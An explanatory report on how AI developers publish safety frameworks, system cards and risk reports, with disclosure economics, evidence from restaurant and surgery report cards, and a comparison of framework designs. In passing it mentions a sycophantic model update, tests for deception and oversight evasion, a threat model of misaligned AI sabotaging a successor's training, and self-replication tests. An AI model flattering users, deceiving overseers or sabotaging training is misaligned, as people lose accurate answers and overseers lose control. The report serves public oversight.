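# Publishing AI safety standards and evaluation results: what developers disclose, how outsiders use it, and what self-reported evidence can show

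## What do AI developers publish about safety, and how did the practice begin?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers of advanced AI models publish safety frameworks and system cards. A developer uses a safety framework to explain how it will identify, test for and manage severe risks, such as the use of its models to make biological weapons. It uses a system card to report how a particular model performed in safety tests, what protections the developer added and what problems remain. The practice grew out of a proposal that a group of mostly Google researchers made in 2018. It spread from 2023 through custom and voluntary promises to governments, and California and the European Union have since written parts of it into law.

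### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as GPT-4 in 2023 or Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026. Because the set of frontier models changes, any rule about them must define which models it covers. In July 2023, the US government and seven companies agreed on a set of promises, most of which applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then released, according to the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*.

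An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. For example, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio made the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot problems in laboratory protocols. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines this test closely.

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a safety framework calls for stronger protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, includes a threshold called CB-1. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and to use them.

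A *safeguard* is any measure a developer takes to prevent harm. For models that may have reached CB-1, Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, which are automatic filters that screen exchanges with the model as they happen.

*Elicitation* means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can on a test, using prompts, tools, training or repeated attempts. For instance, Anthropic found that refusals were lowering its model's scores on some biology tests, so it took several of those scores from a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards.

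A developer uses all of these together. It runs evaluations to learn whether a model has reached a threshold, and if the model has, the framework calls for particular safeguards. An early mistake affects the later steps. If weak elicitation produces a low score, the threshold looks distant, and the developer releases the model with less protection than its own rules would have required.

### Four kinds of document

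Developers now publish four kinds of safety document, which differ in purpose, timing and audience.

| Document | Purpose | Timing | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | To state in advance which severe risks the developer will test for, where its thresholds lie and which safeguards it will apply | Ahead of the models it covers, with later revisions | Regulators, outside assessors, the developer's own staff |
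| System card | To report one model's test results, safeguards and known problems | With a model's release | Customers, researchers, journalists |
| Risk report | To assess the overall risk from a developer's models and safeguards taken together | At intervals, independent of any release | Regulators, policy specialists, outside reviewers |
| Incident report | To explain a particular failure, its causes and the response | After the event | Affected parties, other developers, authorities |

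Some developers write "model card" where others write "system card", and Reed and colleagues use "model report" for both. Safety frameworks have had even more names: OpenAI has a "preparedness framework", Anthropic a "responsible scaling policy" and Google DeepMind a "frontier safety framework".

System cards and risk reports overlap most. Anthropic publishes a card with each model release and uses it to explain whether the new model changes the assessment in the latest risk report, which covers all of the company's models. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act against the intentions of the people responsible for them) as "low", having previously rated it "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The card gives little of the reasoning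 beyond that and refers readers to the August risk report for the discussion, so a reader may need both documents.

### From model cards to safety frameworks

The system card developed from the model card, a short form for describing much simpler models. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers release each model with a record of one to two pages. They were mainly concerned that models work less well for some groups of people than for others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Researchers discovered these errors only after companies had put the systems into use.

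An average accuracy figure can hide poor performance for particular groups, so Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to break their results down by characteristics such as age, sex or skin type. They also asked for results for combinations of groups, since a system may do well on average for women and for darker-skinned people but fail darker-skinned women. The rest of the model card would cover who made the model, which uses they intended and ruled out, what data they used for testing, and any ethical concerns. The paper includes worked examples for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

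The proposal left developers much discretion. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that details of the training data might be impossible to provide in practice, and they did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. They also thought developers would have their own reason to take part, because a card helps potential users choose a model. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, offers some support for this. Its intervention study found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

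Large language models fit this form badly because nobody can list in advance everything people will ask of them. The maker of a smile detector, by contrast, can measure how well it does its one job for different people. OpenAI issued a "system card" for its image generator DALL·E 2, according to the later *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), and used the name again in March 2023 for its new language model, GPT-4. In a footnote to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI credited earlier model cards and system cards as inspiration and explained that its analysis often covered the whole system around the model, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

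The GPT-4 card covered twelve areas of risk, including bias, weapons, cybersecurity, disinformation and economic effects. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to help it understand the risks, in part through red teaming, in which people act as attackers and look for flaws. It also arranged for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, to run a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet do so. With this test, a safety document began to address dangers that no deployed model had yet caused.

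Governments took up the idea within months. On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to red-team their models for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns. According to SSTI, a US policy organisation, they also promised to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases", covering capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and societal risks such as effects on fairness.

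This was the first joint promise by leading developers to publish something like a system card for each major model. PBS noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The commitments were also unclear about whether a report had to appear on the day of release. This became an issue in 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety results, as Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts.

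Two months after the White House announcement, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which, unlike a system card, was mainly about models that had not yet been built. Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023. It focused on catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

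The policy centred on a series of "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at 50% of a list of tasks related to surviving and replicating autonomously. Anthropic would judge a model by what it could do after improvements such as extra training, better prompts and added tools, costing up to 1% of the total training budget. The definition of the threshold included this elicitation because an outsider might make the same improvements after release.

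Each level required its own safeguards. At level 3, Anthropic would secure the model well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal it, and would deploy it only if thorough red-teaming found no risk of catastrophe. In this first version, the company promised to pause training or delay release if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It also promised to publish model cards for significant new models, which made the cards part of the framework.

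In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit later that year, Anthropic described itself as the first major AI company to publish such a policy and credited ARC, the group that had tested GPT-4, with the original suggestion. ARC's evaluation team had advised Anthropic on the details and later became METR, an independent evaluator.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, other companies promised to publish their own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared those of the twelve companies that had done so by then. The frameworks usually include methods for identifying and assessing risks, thresholds, safeguards, conditions for a pause, and rules about who makes decisions. They still broadly follow Anthropic's 2023 design.

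### How the cards changed

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards to be one or two pages long. The GPT-4 card ran to 60 pages. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, has 212 pages. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 244 pages in the card for that model, which came out in May 2026.

The growth from 60 pages to 212 reflects a trend, but also differences in what the two cards cover and which company wrote them. OpenAI attached the GPT-4 card to a separate technical report on the model's abilities, whereas Anthropic's 2026 card includes about 40 pages on capabilities, with tests of coding and office work that interest customers at least as much as safety researchers. Without those pages, it is still nearly three times as long as the GPT-4 card. Anthropic also writes at unusual length. In *GPT 5.5*, his review of an OpenAI card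 from 2026, Mowshowitz complained that it looked stingy beside Anthropic's.

The change in subject is clearer. The 2018 model card was mainly meant to report whether a product worked equally well for different groups of people. In Anthropic's 2026 card, bias and integrity take up about seven pages, including material on political even-handedness and elections. About 49 pages cover alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as people intend, with tests for deception, evading oversight and attempting unauthorised cyberattacks. Another 31 or so pages report how the model compares with the thresholds in the company's safety framework, and 27 cover the possible welfare of the model itself. Readers of the 2026 card therefore also have to judge whether the company has correctly ruled out a catastrophe.

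### Who produces the evidence

Through all these changes, developers have continued to choose the tests, run them, interpret the results and write the report. Early on, Mitchell and colleagues wanted each card to name the organisation behind the model, partly so that readers could infer potential conflicts of interest. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

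OpenAI was fairly open about how it shaped the GPT-4 card. It chose the risk areas and the experts, most of whom had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and it acknowledged that this selection probably influenced what the experts probed and how they interpreted the risks. It also warned that it had cherry-picked the card's examples to illustrate particular harms. Three years later, Anthropic brought in outside testers, including METR, but still ran most of its evaluations in-house. It also decides when to retire a test. It plans to drop one that measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past gene-synthesis companies' screening, because it doubts that the scores reliably indicate whether the designs would work.

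How a developer runs a test can determine what readers learn from it. OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as its predecessor o1, in a format where the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, where the model must identify every correct answer, and Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, but a reader of OpenAI's report would still have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this work.

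Developers have even more discretion in interpreting results. In a 2026 evaluation of how well a model could run an online influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, on the grounds that the test appeared too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as its targets. Those may well be good reasons, but Anthropic weighed them while it had a model to release.

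## Why might publication make AI safer, and when might it fail to?

Publishing a test result can make a model safer only if someone reads the result and acts on it, or if the developer behaves differently because someone might. Publication could improve safety in at least five ways, each of which depends on several steps that can fail.

### How publication could reduce risk

Publication can make AI safer most directly by helping outsiders find errors. If a developer publishes how it tested a model, an outside expert can notice a flaw in the method, and the developer can correct the test before relying on it again. Transformer gives the example of an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or too ready to flatter its users. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, and Transformer argues that outside experts might have spotted the mistake. That is a guess, but outsiders did improve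 on OpenAI's result for o3, when SecureBio retested the model and found progress that OpenAI's own figures had obscured. Experts can do this only if the developer describes its method in enough detail.

Publication can also discourage developers from breaking their promises. Once a developer has announced which safeguards it will add at which capability threshold, outsiders can check whether it does, and it may lose customers, staff or political goodwill if it doesn't. Peter Wildeford described the aim as "making it harder for them to sweep things under the rug". This works only for breaches that outsiders can see. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded Transformer, worried that companies would probably break their safety policies "at least in spirit" if AI became very risky within a few years, because they would not have time to prepare. Employees are the most likely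 to notice such a breach, which is one reason Transformer wants protection for whistleblowers as well as publication.

Publication may also help good methods spread. A developer that publishes a useful test or a workable safeguard saves its rivals the effort of inventing one, and other companies' safety frameworks still broadly follow Anthropic's 2023 design. But companies can copy mistakes just as easily, so it matters that somebody checks the original.

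A fourth benefit is early warning. If a developer discovers that its model can explain new ways to make a biological weapon and promptly tells biosecurity experts and officials, they can start to strengthen their defences before many people have access to such a model. For early warning, speed matters more than completeness. Wildeford wants companies to disclose new capabilities soon after noticing them, because a system card released with the model gives defenders no head start.

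Finally, people could choose to buy from and work for careful developers, which would give other developers a reason to take more care. There is little evidence that they do. The analysis of 32,000 model cards found that the cards have a moderate effect on downloads. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclose considerably more than companies selling to consumers. This could be because business customers ask harder questions, but other explanations are possible. Buyers also care mostly about risks to themselves. A bank has good reason to avoid a model that leaks its data, but much less reason to pay extra for one that is less useful to terrorists, because most of the victims of an attack would be other people.

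### What economic theory predicts

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately gave an optimistic account of why a firm, such as an AI developer, might volunteer unflattering information about itself. They argued that nearly every firm will disclose if buyers are suitably suspicious of silence.

In a simple model, many firms have quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each knows its own quality and can prove it for free. Buyers can't see quality directly, so they assume a silent firm is as good as the average silent firm. If all firms are silent, buyers put each of them at 50, and every firm above 50 gains by disclosing. The remaining silent firms then average 25, so every firm above 25 discloses. The average falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until every firm but the worst has disclosed. Economists call this "unravelling". If it worked for AI, no disclosure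 law would be necessary, because readers could infer from a missing system card that the developer had poor results to hide.

The result changes if disclosure has a cost, *c*, measured on the same scale as quality. Suppose all firms below some quality *t* stay silent. Buyers then value silent firms at *t*/2. A firm exactly at *t* gets *t* − *c* if it discloses and *t*/2 if it stays silent, so it is indifferent when *t* − *c* = *t*/2, or *t* = 2*c*. With a cost of 20, the lowest 40% of firms stay silent and buyers value them at 20. A firm of quality 39 would get 19 by disclosing and 20 by staying silent, so it does not disclose. If the cost is 50 or more, no firm discloses.

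In this example, a fairly modest cost keeps a large share of firms from disclosing, and they are the ones buyers most need to know about. For an AI developer, disclosure takes staff time and can reveal trade secrets or bring bad publicity.

### Where AI departs from the theory

Unravelling depends on firms being able to verify their information at no cost, as Jin and Leslie (2003) note in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. AI developers are far from being able to do so. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the exact test conditions, how far the conclusions generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. A careless developer can therefore publish much the same reassurance as a careful one, so readers learn little from it and the careful developer gains little by publishing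 it.

The theory also assumes that the audience penalises companies that don't disclose. According to Transformer, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a system card, so it evidently thought any penalty would be tolerable. Wan and colleagues found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of their index. They suggest that such companies want to avoid a particularly low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If unravelling were happening, the better companies would be trying hard to set themselves apart.

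Silence can also be hard to interpret. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of voluntary restaurant hygiene grades, reports that the better A-grade restaurants tended not to display their grades, while weaker A restaurants and stronger B restaurants displayed theirs to stand out. The researchers favor the explanation that the best restaurants stayed silent to signal confidence. A famous AI developer might likewise rely on its reputation instead of publishing results.

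A deeper problem is that a developer may not know how dangerous its own model is. An independent analyst quoted in Transformer could not tell from OpenAI's multiple-choice tests whether o1-preview met the company's definition of "high risk", and did not know "if OpenAI can tell either". The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if buyers believe a silent firm may have no information, they cannot conclude from its silence that it is hiding bad news.

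Dye's point is easy to add to the example. Suppose that disclosure is free again, but only half the firms have tested their quality, and an untested firm cannot prove that it is untested. Silent firms now include the untested half, whose average is 50, and tested firms with results below some cut-off *t*, whose average is *t*/2. Buyers put all of them at the combined average, and the cut-off settles where that average equals *t*:

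*t* = (50 + *t*²/200) / (1 + *t*/100)

The solution is about 41, so any tested firm with a result below 41 can now withhold it and pass as untested. In the original example, that firm would have had to disclose its result.

Under these assumptions, a firm still benefits from testing in private, because it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Not testing becomes attractive when a bad result would hurt the firm even if unpublished, as is often the case for AI developers. A high score on a test of weapons-related capabilities may require a developer, under its own safety framework, to add expensive safeguards or delay a release, and the score may later reach a court or a journalist. A developer that skips the test, or makes little effort to draw out the model's full capabilities, avoids these consequences and keeps the benefit of the doubt. A duty to publish whatever results exist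 could therefore do harm unless it comes with a duty to test properly.

### Evidence from restaurants and surgery

Other industries have long experience of publishing quality scores, and two of the best-known studies point in opposite directions.

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began giving each restaurant a card with a letter grade from its hygiene inspection. Restaurants had to display the card in the window if their city had adopted the rule. The county had already been inspecting restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the results.

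Jin and Leslie compared restaurants before and after the change, and used the fact that cities adopted the rule at different times. They found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score, but afterwards restaurants with an A took in about 5% more revenue than those with a B. Inspectors might simply have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital records and found that the cards had cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Results differed only slightly in cities where display was voluntary. This fits the theory of unravelling, although Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants may have expected the rule to become compulsory.

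The finding about illness was very influential but has not survived re-analysis. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data back from 1995 to 1983. The longer series showed that Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused by contaminated eggs, shortly before grading began. Illness was already falling across the region by 1998. That year, reported salmonella fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original statistical model to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy, they found the same apparent effect.

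Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintained that illness had fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but accepted that the difference from the rest of southern California was not statistically significant. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have had benefits beyond the county. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this implausible because San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York, and any wider benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and more gradually elsewhere. Illness instead fell at the same time and by a similar amount across the region, so the outbreak is the better explanation.

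Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, which still stand. But Jin and Leslie had used the hospital records to show that scores rose because kitchens were cleaner, not because inspectors were lenient. Without those records, it is clear that customers responded to the grades and that restaurants got better ones, but much less clear that the food became safer.

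The unfavourable study is about heart surgery. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass operations in December 1990, and Pennsylvania published rates for hospitals and individual surgeons from November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. But surgeons could see signs of illness that were missing from the data, so they could improve their rates by declining patients who were sicker than the data indicated.

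Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether this happened. They used elderly patients' records from 1987 to 1994 to compare trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. They looked at all patients admitted with a heart attack, as well as those who had bypass surgery, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but have little influence over who arrives with a heart attack.

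After the report cards were introduced, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere. Their prior hospital use, the measure of illness, fell by about 4% to 5%, while heart-attack patients as a whole showed no such change. Deaths within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point, so the policy would have looked successful to anyone who examined only surgical patients. Among heart-attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, however, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%.

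One good effect of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the cards left patients worse off over the period they studied, but warned that they had measured only the first few years and that the long-run benefits might be large.

Chen and Meinecke later studied a period in the early 1990s when Pennsylvania's surgeons already had reason to worry about their ratings but patients could not yet see them. They found no sign that surgeons selected patients or that quality improved. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) compares the two studies and concludes that report cards change behaviour only when the public can see them. If that is right, the same pressure leads people to improve their work and to manipulate the figures, and a publication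 policy has to allow for both.

AI developers can manipulate their published results more easily than restaurants or surgeons could. Los Angeles County sends its own inspectors to restaurants, mostly without warning, and made about 75,000 inspections in 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. New York's health department published surgical death rates, which surgeons influenced mainly by choosing their patients. AI developers usually choose the tests, run them and write the report. Researchers also lack a complete set of records, like those hospitals keep, that they could use to detect when a developer has chosen its tests selectively.

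The form of the information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of hygiene scores on the review site Yelp, found that posting the scores reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Customers can read such a warning in a second while choosing where to eat. Few will read a 212-page system card before choosing a chatbot, so publishing one probably has to work through specialists and journalists.

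### Objections to publication

Some safety information is dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker do the same. Developers mainly deal with this by redacting information under rules in their safety frameworks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give their full reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publish a shorter version. This would remove much of the danger, but fewer experts could look for errors, and the public could not tell whether the company had cut a passage because it was dangerous or embarrassing.

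Developers may also fear revealing trade secrets, such as how they train a model or get the best performance from it. Losing these secrets is part of the cost *c* in the example above, and the loss is probably greatest for the leading companies. Yet much of what a reader needs to judge a test, such as who ran it and how many attempts the model had, reveals little about these secrets. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on Wan and colleagues' index, which shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. However, IBM is not competing to build the most capable models and may have less to hide. For more sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share confidential information with financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms.

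A more serious objection is that publication may put candid developers at a disadvantage. A developer that tests its models thoroughly will find more problems than one that tests little. If it reports them, journalists and competitors can quote them, while the less careful developer appears to have a clean record. When Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", it exposed itself to criticism that a company with no published estimate does not face. Dranove and colleagues describe a similar worry among surgeons. A few unlucky deaths can push a surgeon to the bottom of the rankings and ruin their reputation, but an equally lucky run does not bring a matching reward, so a cautious surgeon avoids difficult cases.

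The best remedy for selective reporting is to make all developers answer the same questions, so that a gap in one company's report is as visible as a bad result in another's. Los Angeles did this with its restaurant hygiene grade cards, which had a standard format and gave restaurants no choice about what to show. This would be harder for AI, because models quickly become too capable for existing tests and someone would have to keep revising the questions.

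Standard questions may lead developers to work towards the score and neglect safety. Leslie raised this concern about his own research in an article from Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2005), warning that health insurers with report cards might aim for a high grade even where the criteria did not suit them. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do well on the published safety tests, or report only the tests that make it look good.

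Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own criteria, so that companies could not choose the measures used to judge them. Another check is to look at what happens outside the tests, as Dranove and colleagues did when they followed all heart-attack patients, not only those who had surgery. For AI, this means comparing a developer's published results with the incidents its models cause. If the incidents get worse while the scores improve, the tests probably measure the wrong thing.

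## What do published safety frameworks commit a developer to?

A safety framework commits a developer mainly to a way of making decisions. The developer promises to look for certain dangers, to have particular people judge what it finds, and to publish some account of their judgement. It usually promises safeguards too, but it decides for itself whether they are good enough, and it can rewrite the framework. Anthropic's policy shows how much depends on the wording, because the company has issued nine versions since 2023 and explained the changes in each.

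### Risks, thresholds and tests

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and sets capability thresholds for four dangers. Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1, covers help for people with only a basic technical background. A model reaches the higher threshold if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons that might do as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists.

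The threshold for misaligned systems depends on both what a model can do and how people use it. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that can act independently and deceptively enough to make disastrous sabotage plausible, such as interfering with the training of a successor model. A developer could therefore cross this threshold just by giving an existing model more responsible work.

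The fourth threshold is for automated research. Anthropic will consider it crossed if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both their computing power and their efficiency in using it, a ninefold gain overall. At double the speed, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

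In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the overall pace of progress must double for the threshold to be crossed. If other sources of progress slowed so much that the yearly gain without AI would be only threefold, but AI tools brought it back to its usual ninefold, AI would have doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic would still not treat the threshold as crossed, because progress would be no faster than before. The company wants to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and a steady pace might just continue. That aim is reasonable, but AI could be responsible for half of a company's progress without crossing the threshold.

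Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for cyberattacks. Version 2.2 (2025) listed them as a danger to investigate but did not specify what level of ability would call for stronger safeguards. That version also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, which the thresholds no longer include.

Anthropic has also become less specific about testing. Under version 2.2, it had to run comprehensive tests when a model's improvement matched a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of smaller improvements. If it could not show that the model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it can't yet give much advance detail about which evaluations will be decisive, and asks developers for a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. An outsider can check a model against a fixed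 test more easily than against an argument whose standard the developer sets, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. Some flexibility still makes sense, because tests go out of date quickly.

### What Anthropic promises and what it only recommends

For each threshold, Anthropic now lists two sets of safeguards. One is its own plan, which it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do. The other is a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

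At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic's own commitment nearly matches its recommendation for the industry. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections, which include classifiers, access controls, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. It expects these protections to meet the recommendation.

The gap between what Anthropic promises and what it recommends for the industry is wider for new kinds of weapons. Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a larger range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry be able to stop even well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security at about level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale. That level is meant to withstand most standard operations by the leading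 state-backed hackers. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security standard mainly for attackers without state backing.

The separation changed Anthropic's commitments on automated research. In version 2.2, Anthropic required at least security against theft by states before a model could dramatically accelerate AI development. In version 3.4, it recommends security of about that strength for the industry. Its own plan is to complete some "moonshot" security research projects, keep and analyse comprehensive logs of its AI development, and systematically assess its models' alignment. These steps may prove useful, but completing a security research project doesn't guarantee that a company is secure.

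### Public goals and risk reports

Many of these plans come from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". The company promises to report whether it meets the goals, and to try not to weaken them merely because it is failing to meet them. It hopes the prospect of public failure will push different parts of the company to cooperate on work that conflicts with commercial priorities.

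Whether that works depends on the goals. On 2 April 2026, five weeks after the new policy took effect, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of them by launching its moonshot projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. A company can do both without reducing any risk, although Anthropic did replace the launch goal with more detailed ones.

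The policy's main regular publication is the risk report, which Anthropic must issue every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports, including any model that does large-scale research autonomously. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising the risk.

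A risk report must describe how Anthropic thinks its models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence on their abilities and behaviour, the safeguards and how well they work, and an estimate of the remaining risk. Anthropic must then explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The report must also review decisions to use models internally, departures from the safeguards described in the previous report, and missed roadmap goals. This is more demanding than a promise to publish test scores, because Anthropic must state a conclusion that later events might contradict.

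On safeguards, though, Anthropic commits either to follow the practices described in a risk report or to record noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. Readers could therefore learn of a lapse months after it happened.

The public also sees less than Anthropic's decision-makers do. The policy allows redactions for reasons that "include but are not limited to" legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Intellectual property includes technical details of the models and how Anthropic trains them, which could cover much of the evidence a critic would want. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, which it warns will often be very general. At least 200 employees see the full report, and a wider group of staff sees one with minimal redactions. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model past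 the automated-research threshold and is redacted so significantly that the public can't assess its conclusions. Otherwise it has to arrange one only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, asks for it, and that review may be private.

### Who decides, and who can change the rules

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then share the decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must approve in advance only when Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger because other companies' models pose similar risks.

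Anthropic employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one recipient is an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, the company will also pay an outside organisation to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, with a list of what changed. It does not have to give advance notice or ask outsiders for comments, so the public may not hear of a change until it is in force.

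### How other developers' frameworks compare

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the same basic design. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses thresholds called "critical capability levels". The table compares Anthropic's policy with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

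| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, with an exploratory approach to misalignment |
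| Tests | Evaluations that Anthropic selects and explains in its risk reports | Automated evaluations, with deeper expert tests where needed | Early-warning evaluations, which should raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level |
| Safeguards | Company plans for each threshold, plus stronger recommendations for the industry | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Security measures, plus a reasoned safety case before public release |
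| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group and under a board committee's oversight | Internal governance bodies |
| What the developer publishes or shares | Risk reports every three to six months, and a roadmap | Findings with each frontier release | Information for governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk |
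| Changes | Board approves, and Anthropic lists the differences | OpenAI revises it as a "living document" | Google DeepMind revises it as understanding of the risks develops |

The risks a framework covers affect what the developer must do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that the company's model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person directing each step. OpenAI had never before placed a model at that level, and its framework required stronger safeguards as a result. Anthropic's policy would have required nothing because of that ability alone.

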